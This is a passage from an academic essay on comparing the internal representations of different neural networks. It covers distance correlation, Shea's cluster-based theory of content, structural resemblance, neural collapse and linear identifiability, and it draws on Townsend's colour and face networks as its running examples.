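The smaller face networks are the most informative case. The arrangement of people in one network is almost unrelated to their arrangement in another. Knowing that Anna's photographs lie near Ben's in one network barely helps predict whether they do in another. Yet the networks still get high similarity scores, 0.83 and 0.74, on Laakso and Cottrell's original measure.

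Two networks can produce an overall score like the one Townsend found just by grouping the photographs by person. The 80 CAFE photographs make 3,160 pairs, and 280 of these show the same person twice. Suppose both networks put all photographs of the same person at exactly the same point. Suppose also that the distances between different people average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and vary independently in the two networks. The two lists of distances will still correlate at about 0.84, because both contain the same 280 zeros.

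The same problem affects the 1998 results. With five colours of roughly equal size, about a fifth of all pairs have the same colour, so a correlation of 0.93 is by itself little evidence of whether red is closer to purple than to green in both networks.

In the face networks with 80 hidden units, the arrangement of people was much more consistent, at 0.81 and 0.82. It is not obvious why layer size should matter so much. The smaller networks varied in layer size, while the larger ones all had 80 units, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the hue networks also varied in size and still reached 0.92. Large layers may also retain more of the pattern of distances among the photographs. A wide layer with random starting weights roughly preserves the distances among its inputs, and if training leaves much of that pattern in place, the networks will have similar arrangements because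 they all received the same photographs. Comparing their hidden layers with the photographs would help test this.

It is also unclear whether the shared arrangement corresponds to anything people would recognize. Townsend looked at which faces were closest and furthest apart in one network with 80 units and doubted that people would agree with the ordering. The networks did not necessarily separate men from women, unlike the face network that Churchland discussed. That network had output units for sex, and its hidden layer had first learned to reproduce whole photographs. Townsend's networks learned only to tell individuals apart, so any division that did this was good enough.

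### Colours

Colour categories kept nearly the same arrangement across networks of every size and across the two datasets. When Townsend compared networks trained to recognise five hues with networks trained to recognise ten, using the 627 chips they had in common, the averages for the five shared hues still correlated at 0.90. Adding five intermediate hues did not much disturb how red, yellow, green, blue and purple were placed relative to one another, though a holist could still say that the extra distinctions had changed the meaning of red.

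As a control, Townsend also compared networks trained for different tasks on identical inputs. Hue and lightness networks correlated at 0.17 on the smaller dataset and 0.07 on the larger one. For lightness and saturation the figures were 0.33 and 0.37, and for hue and saturation 0.57 and 0.40. So the task shaped the hidden layer a good deal, and shared inputs alone don't explain the high correlations within a task. The control also gives a better baseline than zero. A score of 0.5 between two colour networks would be no evidence that they had learned the same thing, because networks trained for different tasks can score that high.

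Townsend tested whether the arrangement matched human judgements by comparing the category averages with the Munsell system, in which hues form a circle and lightness and saturation each run along a line. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The Munsell system is based on human judgements, but these were not collected for this comparison.

The hue correlation of 0.89 for the smaller dataset also comes from a fairly easy test. Five evenly spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for non-neighbours, so the networks mainly had to put neighbouring hues closer together. Ten points have five different distances, so the correlation of 0.97 there is more convincing.

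Some of this order was already in the light readings. When Townsend averaged the inputs for each category and compared these averages with the ones in the hidden layer, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.88. The circle of hues was therefore already present in the inputs, but training brought individual samples much closer to it. Over all samples, the inputs correlated with the hidden layers of the hue networks at only 0.30 and 0.20.

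This may also explain why the results for colours differed so much from those for faces. Hues shade into one another, so chips such as a yellowish green somewhat favour an arrangement with green next to yellow. Ten people's faces have no such natural order, and placing one person's photographs next to another's does little to help a network that only has to name them. If so, separate networks should arrange their clusters similarly when the categories form a continuum, but otherwise share little more than which items belong to each cluster.

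### What pairing by sample assumes

All these scores depend on knowing which points in the two networks correspond. Laakso and Cottrell assume that each point is labeled with the sample that caused it. This avoids asking what the point means, but it requires both networks to receive the same samples, and it treats a sample as the same thing for both.

The sequential networks show how much that last assumption can hide. A network with the real encoding responds to the light that a red chip reflects, while a sequential network responds to the chip's number being between 001 and 115. Both may group the 115 red chips into one cluster, and a matching based on shared samples would then pair the two clusters perfectly. But if we gave both networks a new red chip numbered 628, the first would probably recognize the colour, while the second would have only a number from the purple end of the list.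 The camouflaged-tank story describes the same problem, but this example comes from networks that researchers built and published results on. The low correlation of about 0.3 may therefore count in the measure's favour, since the two kinds of network were responding to different things.

The requirement of identical samples has also drawn criticism, since people learn what dogs are from different dogs. Francisco Calvo Garzón's *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003; abstract on PhilArchive) takes up Fodor and Lepore's point that two individuals may have completely different histories. According to Townsend, Calvo Garzón objected that the method works only for networks with identical inputs and tasks, which is very unrealistic.

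The objection is partly right. The researcher must measure both networks on the same samples, but the networks can have learned from different ones. Townsend's networks for five and ten hues, for example, had learned from different sets of chips. The method cannot compare two networks that have no inputs in common, such as one that sees colours and one that reads colour words.

Townsend suggests comparing category averages instead, since two networks can each have an average for red even if they have never seen the same red chip. This removes the need for shared samples but brings back some of the circularity. The researcher pairs two averages because people have labelled both sets of samples "red", which is close to assuming that the two clusters stand for the same thing. The comparison can still fail, as it did for the smaller face networks, so it tests whether the categories have the same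 arrangement, but it provides no independent evidence about which category in one network corresponds to which in the other.

### Why a score for the layer does not match clusters

Even with perfect pairing, a distance correlation is a single number for two whole layers, and it can be high when some clusters don't correspond. Suppose network A has five tight colour clusters of 125 samples each, all equally far apart. Network B has the same clusters, except that green and blue lie almost on top of each other. The outgoing weights might still separate green from blue, but anyone looking at the layer would find four clusters. The two lists of distances correlate at 0.80, about the level that Laakso and Cottrell took as evidence of agreement across encodings. The correlation doesn't show which clusters fail to match.

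The score can also be misleadingly low. If two networks arrange the samples inside each cluster very differently, the correlation may drop even though the clusters contain exactly the same samples. Townsend's saturation networks had lower overall scores than the lightness networks, 0.81 against 0.96 on the smaller dataset, although their category averages agreed slightly better. They were also worse at the task, labelling about 90% of the chips correctly, so their lower scores may reflect mistakes about particular chips more than a different overall arrangement.

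Neuroscientists have had related problems with representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed as a way to compare brains and models using distances between representations. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that findings in that field could contradict each other because researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism when they compare complex systems.

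Matching a particular cluster takes a different calculation. A researcher has to decide where the clusters are in each network, then count how many samples each cluster in one shares with each cluster in the other. If a cluster in A contains 115 samples and one in B contains 110 of the same samples and few others, they are good candidates for a match, wherever the remaining clusters lie. In the example with green and blue, the count would show that A's green and blue clusters both fall inside a single cluster in B, which cannot be seen from the correlation of 0.80.

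## Clusters as carriers of content identified before the content is assigned

Counting shared samples can pair a cluster in one network with a cluster in another, but it doesn't show that either cluster represents anything. Nicholas Shea gives the most detailed account of why a cluster might. He first uses the way the network works to identify which states could carry content, and only then assigns content to them, whereas most theorists begin by asking what the states mean. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007) presents this proposal as a call to be explicit about which entities carry content. If researchers can work in this order, they avoid circular matching, because they find the clusters before anyone says what they mean.

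### What a vehicle has to explain

A trained network's architecture, its weights and the function inside each unit determine how it responds to any input. But a second network that learns the same task usually ends up with quite different weights, so a list of weights cannot explain why both succeed. Shea therefore sets four requirements on a vehicle of content. Researchers must be able to describe it without specifying the exact weights or activity of a particular network. It must be part of the mechanism by which the network does its task. Other networks that learned the task must be able to have the same vehicle. Finally, it must help explain how a network gets samples right that were not in its training set. This last requirement addresses the sceptical view that networks merely have enough weights to fit whatever examples they receive, since such a network would do well on new samples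 only by luck.

Shea mainly argues against the microfeature view, on which each hidden unit has its own content. The view comes from treating hidden units like output units. To find out what a hidden unit represents, researchers collect the samples that activate it and look for what they have in common, which is often nothing simple. A unit in a colour network might turn out to represent "fairly red, or dark green, or a very pale blue". Some philosophers concluded that if brains work like this, nothing in them has the contents we ordinarily ascribe to people's thoughts. Shea thinks the contents look strange because researchers assigned them to the wrong carriers, the individual units.

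The view also makes it hard for layers of different sizes to share the same content, as Shea pointed out in his reply to Fodor and Lepore, and it is unclear how the view could explain success on new samples. His sharpest objection is that it absurdly implies that even a network with random weights has content, since a researcher can always find some complicated feature shared by the samples that activate a unit.

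A defender of microfeatures could reply that a unit's response represents something only if training produced it. Untrained layers can also have clusters, since random weights often preserve groups that already exist in the inputs. Shea can avoid ascribing content to these clusters because he counts only clusters of samples that the network classifies correctly, and an untrained network classifies few correctly. Defenders of microfeatures could adopt the same condition, but they would still have trouble explaining how layers of different sizes can have the same content.

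### Why closeness matters

Clusters meet the requirement about mechanism because patterns that lie close together have similar effects on the next layer. For any unit in that layer, the total inputs produced by two hidden patterns differ by at most the distance between the patterns multiplied by the length of the unit's incoming weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If that length is 5 and the patterns are 0.02 apart, the totals differ by at most 0.1.

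A network might also organize its activity in some other way that researchers fail to notice. Shea replies that closeness is the only relation between patterns that ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. He adds that the goal of training is to produce clusters in the output layer, since all the red samples must end up with nearly the same output. Bringing them closer together in the hidden layer is progress towards this.

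The reply is weaker than it sounds, because after training the weights are fixed. NETtalk's 80 hidden units feed 26 output units, so a hidden pattern can shift in at least 54 independent directions without affecting the output. Two patterns could be far apart in those directions and still produce the same output. Closeness is therefore sufficient for similar treatment but not necessary, and a researcher who clusters by distance alone might split patterns that the network treats alike into two clusters.

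Shea suggests a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. The researcher measures how strongly the next layer reacts to a small shift away from each point in the space, and marks a boundary wherever the reaction exceeds some threshold. Clusters with no boundary between them can then merge, and a cluster that straddles a boundary can split. Shea leaves it to others to find out whether this is useful in practice.

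Shea also offers two versions of the idea that clusters are vehicles. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the patterns at the centres of the clusters, and any other pattern counts as a mixture of these. In the radical version, all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a computer treats any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. Townsend, who credits the point to the philosopher Jon Opie, objects that networks transform particular patterns and not whole regions, so it is hard to see how a region could cause anything. One can avoid the problem by treating each pattern in the region as a separate vehicle with the same content. But Shea admits that the comparison with voltages is still inexact, because later layers may respond to where a pattern lies within its cluster. If they do, he needs a second, finer set of vehicles.

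### How new samples justify ascribing content

Shea's argument for content starts from an observation that several modellers made in the late 1980s and after. When a trained network receives a new sample, its hidden activity often falls into one of the clusters that training produced. From the hidden layer onwards, the network then processes the sample just as it processed some of the training inputs, and its answer is usually right. This success would be remarkably lucky unless the new sample shared some property with the old ones, the property mattered for the task, and the cluster tracked it. Shea argues that explaining the success this way already treats the cluster as representing the property.

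He therefore ascribes content only when the network gets some new samples right, those samples fall into the same clusters as training samples because they share a property with the training samples, and that property is relevant to the task. Experiments are needed to find out how many networks meet these conditions.

Townsend's hue networks correctly classified over 99% of the withheld chips in the smaller dataset, but a network can be that accurate without having clusters. Suppose that a network's hidden layer spreads the chips evenly along a line from dark to light, and that the outgoing weights divide the line into eight stretches, one for each grade of lightness. New chips would land in the right stretch, although the line has no gaps and therefore no clusters. Shea would then have no vehicles of content to identify, even though the network succeeds by keeping track of lightness. Real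 networks can come close to this. Townsend plotted the hidden layers of some small colour networks and found that the points bunch along the edges and corners of the space, without always leaving a wide gap between neighbouring colours.

Clusters sometimes correspond to properties the network was not trained to output. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about how people in a family are related, and the network became sensitive to the people's age and nationality. Jeffrey Elman trained one to predict the next word in a text, with each word coded as a string of binary digits. Its clusters separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals.

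Thornton (1994) reconsidered what cluster analyses like Elman's imply in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had found similar linguistic categories by analysing the statistics of text. If nouns and verbs separate without a trained network, finding them in a hidden layer shows that the text contains the distinction, but showing that the network relies on it takes further evidence. This makes Shea's condition that samples fall into a cluster because of a shared property both important and hard to check.

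### What a cluster represents

To find a cluster's content, Shea takes the correctly classified training samples that fall into it and looks for a property that they share and that distinguishes them from samples in the other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent, meaning it must help cause the output property or be part of what constitutes it. When a sample activates the cluster, the network represents that the sample has the property.

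The cluster's content is a complete claim, something like "this one is red", although the cluster has no separate parts for "this one" and "red". The claim can only be about the sample the network is currently processing. Shea accepts that such clusters are not concepts, so he would not disagree with Fonseca on that point.

The relevance condition is meant to exclude artificial properties. Every chip in the red cluster is also "red or older than the Earth", and no other chip is, but nobody would say the cluster represents that. Shea excludes such combinations because they don't figure in natural laws, and he leaves the explanation of why they don't to metaphysics. It isn't obvious that colours figure in natural laws either, since quite different spectra can look the same red to people. Shea could reply that being red is constitutively relevant to an output that means "red", but then the purpose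 of the output determines which properties count as natural.

A cluster misrepresents a new sample when the sample falls into it without having the property the cluster represents. The output will usually be wrong as well, but the hidden layer and the output can each be wrong without the other. NETtalk could correctly treat a letter as a vowel and still choose the wrong vowel. A network could also misclassify a sample in the hidden layer and then, by chance, give the right answer. These cases are possible because a hidden cluster can represent something other than what the outputs represent.

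### The same clusters in a different arrangement

The distances between clusters help a researcher find the clusters, but Shea's rule then assigns contents using only the samples and the outputs. Two networks can therefore share all their contents even if they arrange their clusters quite differently.

Suppose two networks classify 100 chips by colour, with 25 each of red, yellow, green and blue. In both networks, chips of the same colour produce identical hidden patterns, and the four patterns are equally spaced along a line. The order along the line is red, yellow, green, blue in network A and yellow, blue, red, green in network B. With suitable outgoing weights, either network can classify every chip correctly.

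| Pair of clusters | Steps apart in A | Steps apart in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 2 |
| Red and green | 2 | 1 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 1 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | 3 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 2 |

The six distances between clusters in A have a correlation of −0.80 with those in B. Across all 4,950 pairs of chips, the correlation is 0.19, and it is positive only because the 1,200 pairs of the same colour have a distance of zero in both networks. Yet each cluster in A contains exactly the same 25 chips as its counterpart in B, so on Shea's account the two networks represent the same four colours. Townsend's smaller face networks may be a real example, since they arranged people in almost unrelated ways but still named them accurately.

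A low distance correlation is therefore no evidence that contents differ. Shea thinks a high one is sufficient for shared content, provided the networks learned the same task from the same samples. He reasons that the networks then have the same clusters, to which his rule assigns the same contents. But he concedes in a footnote that the measure doesn't detect clusters directly, so two networks could score highly without having any. Networks can also score 0.80 with different numbers of clusters, as in the earlier example where green and blue merged. A high correlation is sufficient only when it is close to perfect and a researcher has separately established that both networks have clusters.

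Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that a follower of Churchland cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer Fodor and Lepore's point about people who know different things. As Shea reports the argument, networks that learn from different samples, or from the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their points differently, so the measure will give a low score even if the points have the same contents.

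Shea agrees that the measure can miss shared content, but he argues that the arrangement of points still matters because researchers need it to find the clusters. He compares a cluster's content to a word's reference, the thing the word picks out, rather than to its sense, the way a speaker thinks of that thing. This reply defends Shea's theory but does little to defend Churchland's, which did make the arrangement part of the content, so Calvo Garzón's conclusion about Churchland still holds.

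The claim that arrangements will almost certainly differ now looks too strong, because Townsend's networks for five and ten hues learned from different chips but arranged their shared hues similarly. The claim fits the smaller face networks much better.

Shea's view also has a drawback, because the arrangement can help explain a network's mistakes. If noise shifts a red chip's activity slightly along the line, network A will probably classify the chip as yellow, while network B will classify it as blue or green, so the two networks will make different errors even though they share their contents. Shea sensibly treats the arrangement as a further level at which to compare networks, but then shared content explains only part of what the networks do.

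### Where content enters the theory

Evan Tiffany, who objected to Churchland's way of pairing corners, also argued that this method of picking out vehicles presupposes a theory of content, because somebody has to label the points with contents before comparing two spaces. Shea replies that he finds the clusters in one network at a time. Comparing networks does require labels, but "chip 17" is enough, and a researcher can use it without knowing that chip 17 is red. This is a good answer to Tiffany, but content enters the theory in three other places.

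The modeller decides what the outputs mean, for example that a certain unit means "red", and training adjusts the weights accordingly. Shea openly derives the content of hidden clusters from this decision. This causes no problem for matching hidden clusters, because the decision doesn't settle which clusters exist or which ones correspond. It also helps with the earlier problem of a car network and a face network that happen to have the same geometry, since their outputs mean different things.

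But taking the meaning of the outputs for granted limits what the theory can explain. In a passage that Townsend quotes from the 2007 paper, Shea says he describes which content to ascribe to a cluster without trying to capture what gives it that content. Animals have no modeller, and he suggests that evolved purposes might take over the modeller's role. His example is a study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These cells also trigger the tongue, which was important evidence that their function is to catch flies.

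Content also enters through the choice of samples. Shea runs the cluster analysis only on samples that the network classifies correctly, so a researcher must know the right answers before looking for clusters. This restriction hardly matters for very accurate networks, and the researcher can check its effect by repeating the analysis on all the samples. It matters more for Townsend's saturation networks, which misclassified about a tenth of the chips. Many of these chips were probably close to the border between two grades, and leaving them out would make the clusters look more separate than they are. If two networks each classified 90% of the chips correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on only about 81% of the chips, and the researcher could compare the networks only on those.

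Shea does need to use only correctly classified samples when working out what a cluster represents. If an orange training chip is left in the red cluster, the samples no longer have redness in common. The content becomes something like "red or orange", and the network's classification of the orange chip no longer counts as a mistake. Researchers can avoid both problems by using all the samples to find the clusters and only the correct ones to assign content.

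The harmful case concerns where to draw the line between clusters. In his description of processing topography analysis, Shea says that researchers should consider the clusters' candidate contents when deciding whether to merge or split them, so that each ends up with a fairly simple content. Suppose that green and blue chips form one continuous smear in each of two networks. "Green or blue" is not a simple content, so the researcher divides both smears at the boundary between the colours. The resulting green and blue clusters match perfectly across the networks, but the matching is circular because it results only from the researcher using the same two colour words both times.

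It is tempting to choose clusters by their content because the right number of clusters is often unclear. Shea allows for clusters of clusters. For example, a network might have one cluster for dogs and one for cats inside a larger cluster for mammals. A researcher who chooses the level by its content can make two cluster trees seem to agree, even when cutting both at a fixed height would show that they differ.

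To avoid this, researchers can fix the rule for merging and splitting before they look at what the samples are. They can still measure how the next layer reacts to small shifts, because that measurement uses only weights and activity. Shea could accept this change without giving up much of his view. He argues that theories of vehicles and of content have to develop together, but he also holds that vehicles must be identifiable from a system's internal properties, and the stricter procedure meets that requirement.

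### Properties that always occur together

Even with the order of steps corrected, Shea's rule can assign the wrong content. In the story of the camouflaged tanks, the photographs in one group share two properties that distinguish them from the rest: they show a tank, and they were taken in the morning. But the rule requires the property to be relevant to whether there is a tank, and morning light neither causes tanks nor makes anything a tank. Applied mechanically, the rule therefore assigns tanks as the content of the cluster, although Shea says the network had become sensitive to the light.

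He can respond that the cluster has no content, because the network failed on new photographs. But whether the network fails depends on which new photographs the researcher uses. If the researcher had held back a few from the original batch, the network would have classified them correctly, and they would have fallen into the right clusters because of the light. A list of which photographs fall into which cluster cannot show that the light was the reason.

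If a second network had learned the shapes of tanks instead, the rule would assign the same content to both clusters. Shea is therefore wrong that nothing could justify different contents for networks with the same clusters, training samples and outputs. The only remedy is to test both networks on samples in which the properties don't occur together, such as tanks photographed in the afternoon. Dujmović and colleagues have since deliberately built this kind of coincidence into simulations.

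Some properties necessarily occur together. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, so no sample could show which of the two properties a cluster represents. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzón (1999) defended the thesis, associated with Quine, that there is no fact about which of several such candidates a term refers to. This indeterminacy is less of a problem for matching clusters, because if nothing could distinguish equal sides from equal angles in either network, the two clusters are at least indeterminate in the same way.

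### Polytopes

In a 2016 account that Townsend describes, Feraz Azhar works back from the outputs instead of having to find clusters. Suppose two hidden units with activities h₁ and h₂ feed one output unit with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.3. A positive output means one class and a negative output means the other. The line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 then divides the hidden space into two regions. With more units the boundaries are flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space, and Azhar calls the regions polytopes.

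The content of a polytope is the input class with which it shares the most information. For a class x and a polytope y, Azhar calculates

p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

where p(x, y) is the proportion of all samples that belong to x and fall into y. Suppose there are five red and five green samples, and that one polytope contains all five reds and one stray green. That polytope scores 0.37 for red and −0.16 for green, so it represents red despite the stray. The other polytope contains four greens and scores 0.40 for green.

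This method gives exact boundaries and can handle misclassified samples from the start. It also works for the line of chips from dark to light, where the grades have no gaps between them. But it helps little with matching. If two networks have the same outputs, a researcher can pair their polytopes by output label without learning anything new about the hidden layers. The method would also miss many categories that make hidden layers interesting. The words that Elman's network treated as animate nouns do not all lead to the same next word, so no single output region has to correspond to them.

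Polytopes can also contain large areas that no real sample reaches. Townsend fed a trained colour network random inputs, up to 100,000 at a time. These inputs produced hidden patterns throughout the space, though more densely near its boundaries, while the patterns from real colour chips occupied much less of it. Shea's clusters cover only the regions where real samples fall, which makes them better evidence of what a network learned to distinguish.

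### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie treat the arrangement that Shea leaves out of content as most important. *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content* (O'Brien 1998) argues that connectionism had brought a new focus on the vehicles of representation, which many people had overlooked. In later work that Townsend discusses, O'Brien and Opie say that a network's hidden patterns represent a domain because together they have a structure that resembles it.

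The resemblance O'Brien and Opie have in mind is between relations, so a pattern for red need not itself be red. On a weather map, closely spaced isobars (lines of equal pressure) correspond to steep changes in pressure, even though pressure is nothing like distance on paper. More formally, at least some objects and relations in one system must pair one-to-one with objects and relations in the other, so that whenever a paired relation holds between paired objects in the first system, its counterpart holds between their counterparts in the second. O'Brien and Opie acknowledge that this is a weak condition. Requiring the pairing to cover every object and preserve every relation would strengthen it, but few networks would then qualify.

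In the example with four colours, network A puts the hues in their usual order and network B does not. On this view, A represents the colours better than B, although both name every chip correctly. For Shea, they represent the same things. Shea's answer is enough to explain why both networks give the right names, but explaining which colours each network confuses requires knowing how it arranges them.

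Townsend, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, concludes that structural resemblance explains the colour networks more fully than clusters or polytopes do. The evidence for colours is good, since the networks' arrangement matched the Munsell system even though the training targets didn't include the order of the hues. But the face networks, whose categories have no natural order, don't support a general theory.

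The two theories also differ over what can be matched. According to Townsend, Shea allows a single cluster in one network to correspond to a cluster in another even if no other clusters do. If content comes from the structure of the whole set, a cluster has no content to compare until someone has established how it relates to the others.

*Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) combines structure with a requirement about use. It uses a mathematical relation called an infomorphism to describe a match between two ways of classifying things. For two networks that receive the same chips, the relation holds if a chip falls into a cluster in the first network exactly when it falls into that cluster's counterpart in the second. The graded version requires this for only some chips and some clusters. Even a poor match could meet that condition, so researchers also have to measure how far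 the relation holds.

Mamak and Miłkowski don't think such a match is enough for representation. In their view, a system must also be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether two sources are consistent. A typewriter responds to every keystroke, but its response doesn't depend on what the words mean. A network that classifies a colour chip in a single pass has nothing to check its answer against, so by this standard its clusters may carry information without representing anything. Shea requires only that a cluster can be wrong about a sample and that its content explains the network's success.

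### Applying the theory to language models

Philosophers have begun to revisit this debate with current AI in mind. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that Churchland worked closely with neural-network research for most of three decades. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of text, much as Elman's network did, so one can ask whether Shea's rule would work for them.

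The rule's dependence on outputs becomes a problem for language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and several continuations are usually acceptable, so there is no obvious set of correctly classified samples from which to find the clusters or their contents. The relevance condition also excludes much less than it does for colours, because almost any property of a passage, including its topic, its tone and its author's nationality, can affect the next word. The rule is easier to apply to a model with a narrower task and a few fixed answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

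Another difficulty is that models may do more than sort inputs. *Moving Beyond Content‐Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Shea, 2021) describes a basic deep network as having a large collection of input-output dispositions that it acquires in parallel, and notes that researchers increasingly supplement such networks to overcome their limits. A language model that compares its draft answer with a document and corrects any contradiction it finds comes closer to Mamak and Miłkowski's standard than a colour network does. But the states involved in the comparison may be sequences of activity over many steps, in which case clusters in a single layer might be the wrong things to match. Shea allowed for this in 2003, when he proposed that the vehicles in networks with feedback are processes that unfold over time.

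## Mathematical results on why separate networks might form the same clusters

Shea's theory explains what could make two matched clusters have the same content, but not why networks with different starting weights would form matching clusters. Researchers have since proved theorems about when this should happen. Those on neural collapse cover classifiers that are trained long after they get every training example right. Those on identifiability cover networks that assign the same probabilities to the same answers. Those on natural latents are about observers rather than networks, and give conditions under which two observers of one environment must arrive at the same hidden variable.

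### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers of three standard designs on seven datasets, and continued training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The loss can still fall at that point because they used cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss without changing the error rate.

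During this late phase, the points in the last hidden layer for all training images of a class converged towards a single point, the class centre. The centres moved to equal distances from their common average and from one another. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's centre, and the network's answer became the label of the nearest centre.

The angle between the centres follows from a short calculation. Put the origin at the average of the K class centres and scale each centre to length 1. The K vectors then add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. That squared length contains K ones, from multiplying each vector by itself, and K(K − 1) copies of the cosine c between two different vectors. So K + K(K − 1)c = 0, which gives

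c = −1/(K − 1)

With two classes, the centres are opposite each other. With five colours, the cosine between any two centres is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees, and they are 1.58 apart. Equally spaced vectors cannot be further apart than this. The arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so ten classes need at least nine hidden units.

Most of the theory simplifies the network drastically. *CÆNL* (2026), which builds a training method on neural collapse, describes an analysis by Zhu and colleagues that treats the hidden activity of each training sample as a free variable instead of the output of earlier layers. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large activities and weights. If the output weights are fixed, finding the activity with the lowest total of loss and penalty is the same problem for every sample in a class. This problem has exactly one solution,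 because the loss never curves downwards and the penalty curves upwards in every direction. All samples in a class therefore end up with the same activity, which shrinks the class to a point. Proving that these points are equally spaced takes a longer argument, which relies on the classes being interchangeable because they all have the same number of samples.

The activities in a real network can't be set freely, so Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, analysed ResNets and transformers with their actual layers and data. They proved that the best possible weights produce approximate collapse, and that the approximation improves as the network gets deeper. The proof doesn't show that training will find those weights. Collapse also isn't always optimal, since *CÆNL* reports work on deep versions of the simplified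 model in which arrangements using fewer dimensions do better.

### A perfect score from shared labels alone

If neural collapse is complete in two networks trained on the same samples with the same labels, their distance correlation is exactly 1, even if the networks differ in their number of hidden units, their starting weights and the features of the samples they rely on. In the first network, two samples with the same label are 0 apart and two with different labels are a fixed distance a apart. In the second, these distances are 0 and b. Every distance in the second network is therefore b/a times the corresponding distance in the first, which makes the correlation 1.

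Two networks could recognize camouflaged tanks by different cues, one by the tanks' shapes and the other by the morning light. If both networks collapsed, each would map all the tank photographs to one point and all the other photographs to another, and the correlation would be 1. Beyond a certain point, further training therefore raises the correlation while making it less informative about what the networks have learned.

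Townsend's more detailed scores wouldn't help either. All distances within a category would be 0 and all distances between category averages would be equal, so the lists being correlated would have no variation and the correlation would be undefined. In nearly collapsed networks, these scores would compare whatever small irregularities remained.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the older colour experiments. Laakso and Cottrell's first networks had three hidden units, too few for five equidistant points, which need four dimensions. Townsend's hue networks placed the hues in roughly a circle, which equidistant points cannot form. The smaller face networks seem more likely to be affected. If their class centres were nearly equidistant, the remaining differences might be mostly random, which would explain why Townsend found that the arrangement of people hardly correlated between networks.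 But this can't be the full explanation, because some of those layers had only five units, too few for ten equidistant centres, and the larger face networks did agree on the arrangement.

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse in the last hidden layer, on training images, with classes of equal size. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms their finding for training images but reports that a standard classifier fails to collapse on new images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It is therefore safer to calculate distances on new samples, preferably ones that separate the possible cues. According to theoretical work described in *CÆNL*, collapse on the training set can also occur in networks that do badly on new samples. Shea would not ascribe content to the clusters of such a network, however tight they were.

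Neural collapse helps match clusters between networks only because the samples or their labels already identify which clusters correspond. Without this information, every pairing of equidistant clusters fits equally well.

### Equal outputs and linear maps

Here, a network is identifiable if its outputs determine its hidden representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that a large family of networks is identifiable up to a linear map. The family includes many classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

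In these networks, f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer for an input x, and each label y has its own vector of output weights, g(y). The probability of a label is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. If we divide the probability of label a by that of label b, the sum cancels. The logarithm of the ratio is then f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). A second network with the same probabilities has the same ratios, so writing its functions as f\* and g\* gives

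f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f\*(x) · (g\*(a) − g\*(b))

Each pair of labels provides one such equation. If the layer has M units, M suitable pairs are enough to solve for f\*(x), and the solution is a matrix multiplied by f(x). The matrix is the same for every input because it depends only on the output weights.

"Suitable" here means that the M differences between output vectors must be linearly independent in both networks. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 labels. Language models usually meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens as labels and a far smaller hidden layer. An image classifier with ten labels and several hundred hidden units has too few labels to meet it.

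The theorem is of limited help for clusters, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. In an invented example, two networks each have two hidden units and three labels. The first network's output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second's are (4, 0), (0, 0.25) and (0, 0).

| Sample | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
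| C | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |

Both networks assign exactly the same probabilities to all three labels for every sample. For B, the first label gets 96% in both. Yet A is close to C and far from B in the first network, and close to B and far from C in the second. The correlation between the two networks' distances is −0.44. A cluster analysis would therefore group the samples differently in the two networks, even though their outputs are identical.

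*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a similar point about representational similarity analysis. Parts of the geometry that don't matter for the task can dominate the comparison, so networks that do the same thing can look arbitrarily different.

A linear map preserves flat boundaries, so if a plane separates the red samples from the rest in one network, a plane also separates them in the other. Whitening each layer undoes the stretching by transforming the activity so that it varies equally in every direction. Once both layers have been whitened on the same samples, they differ only by a rotation or reflection, so all distances between samples are the same in both and cluster analysis gives the same result. However, whitening also makes a direction in which activity hardly varies count as much as the most important one.

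### When outputs are only nearly equal

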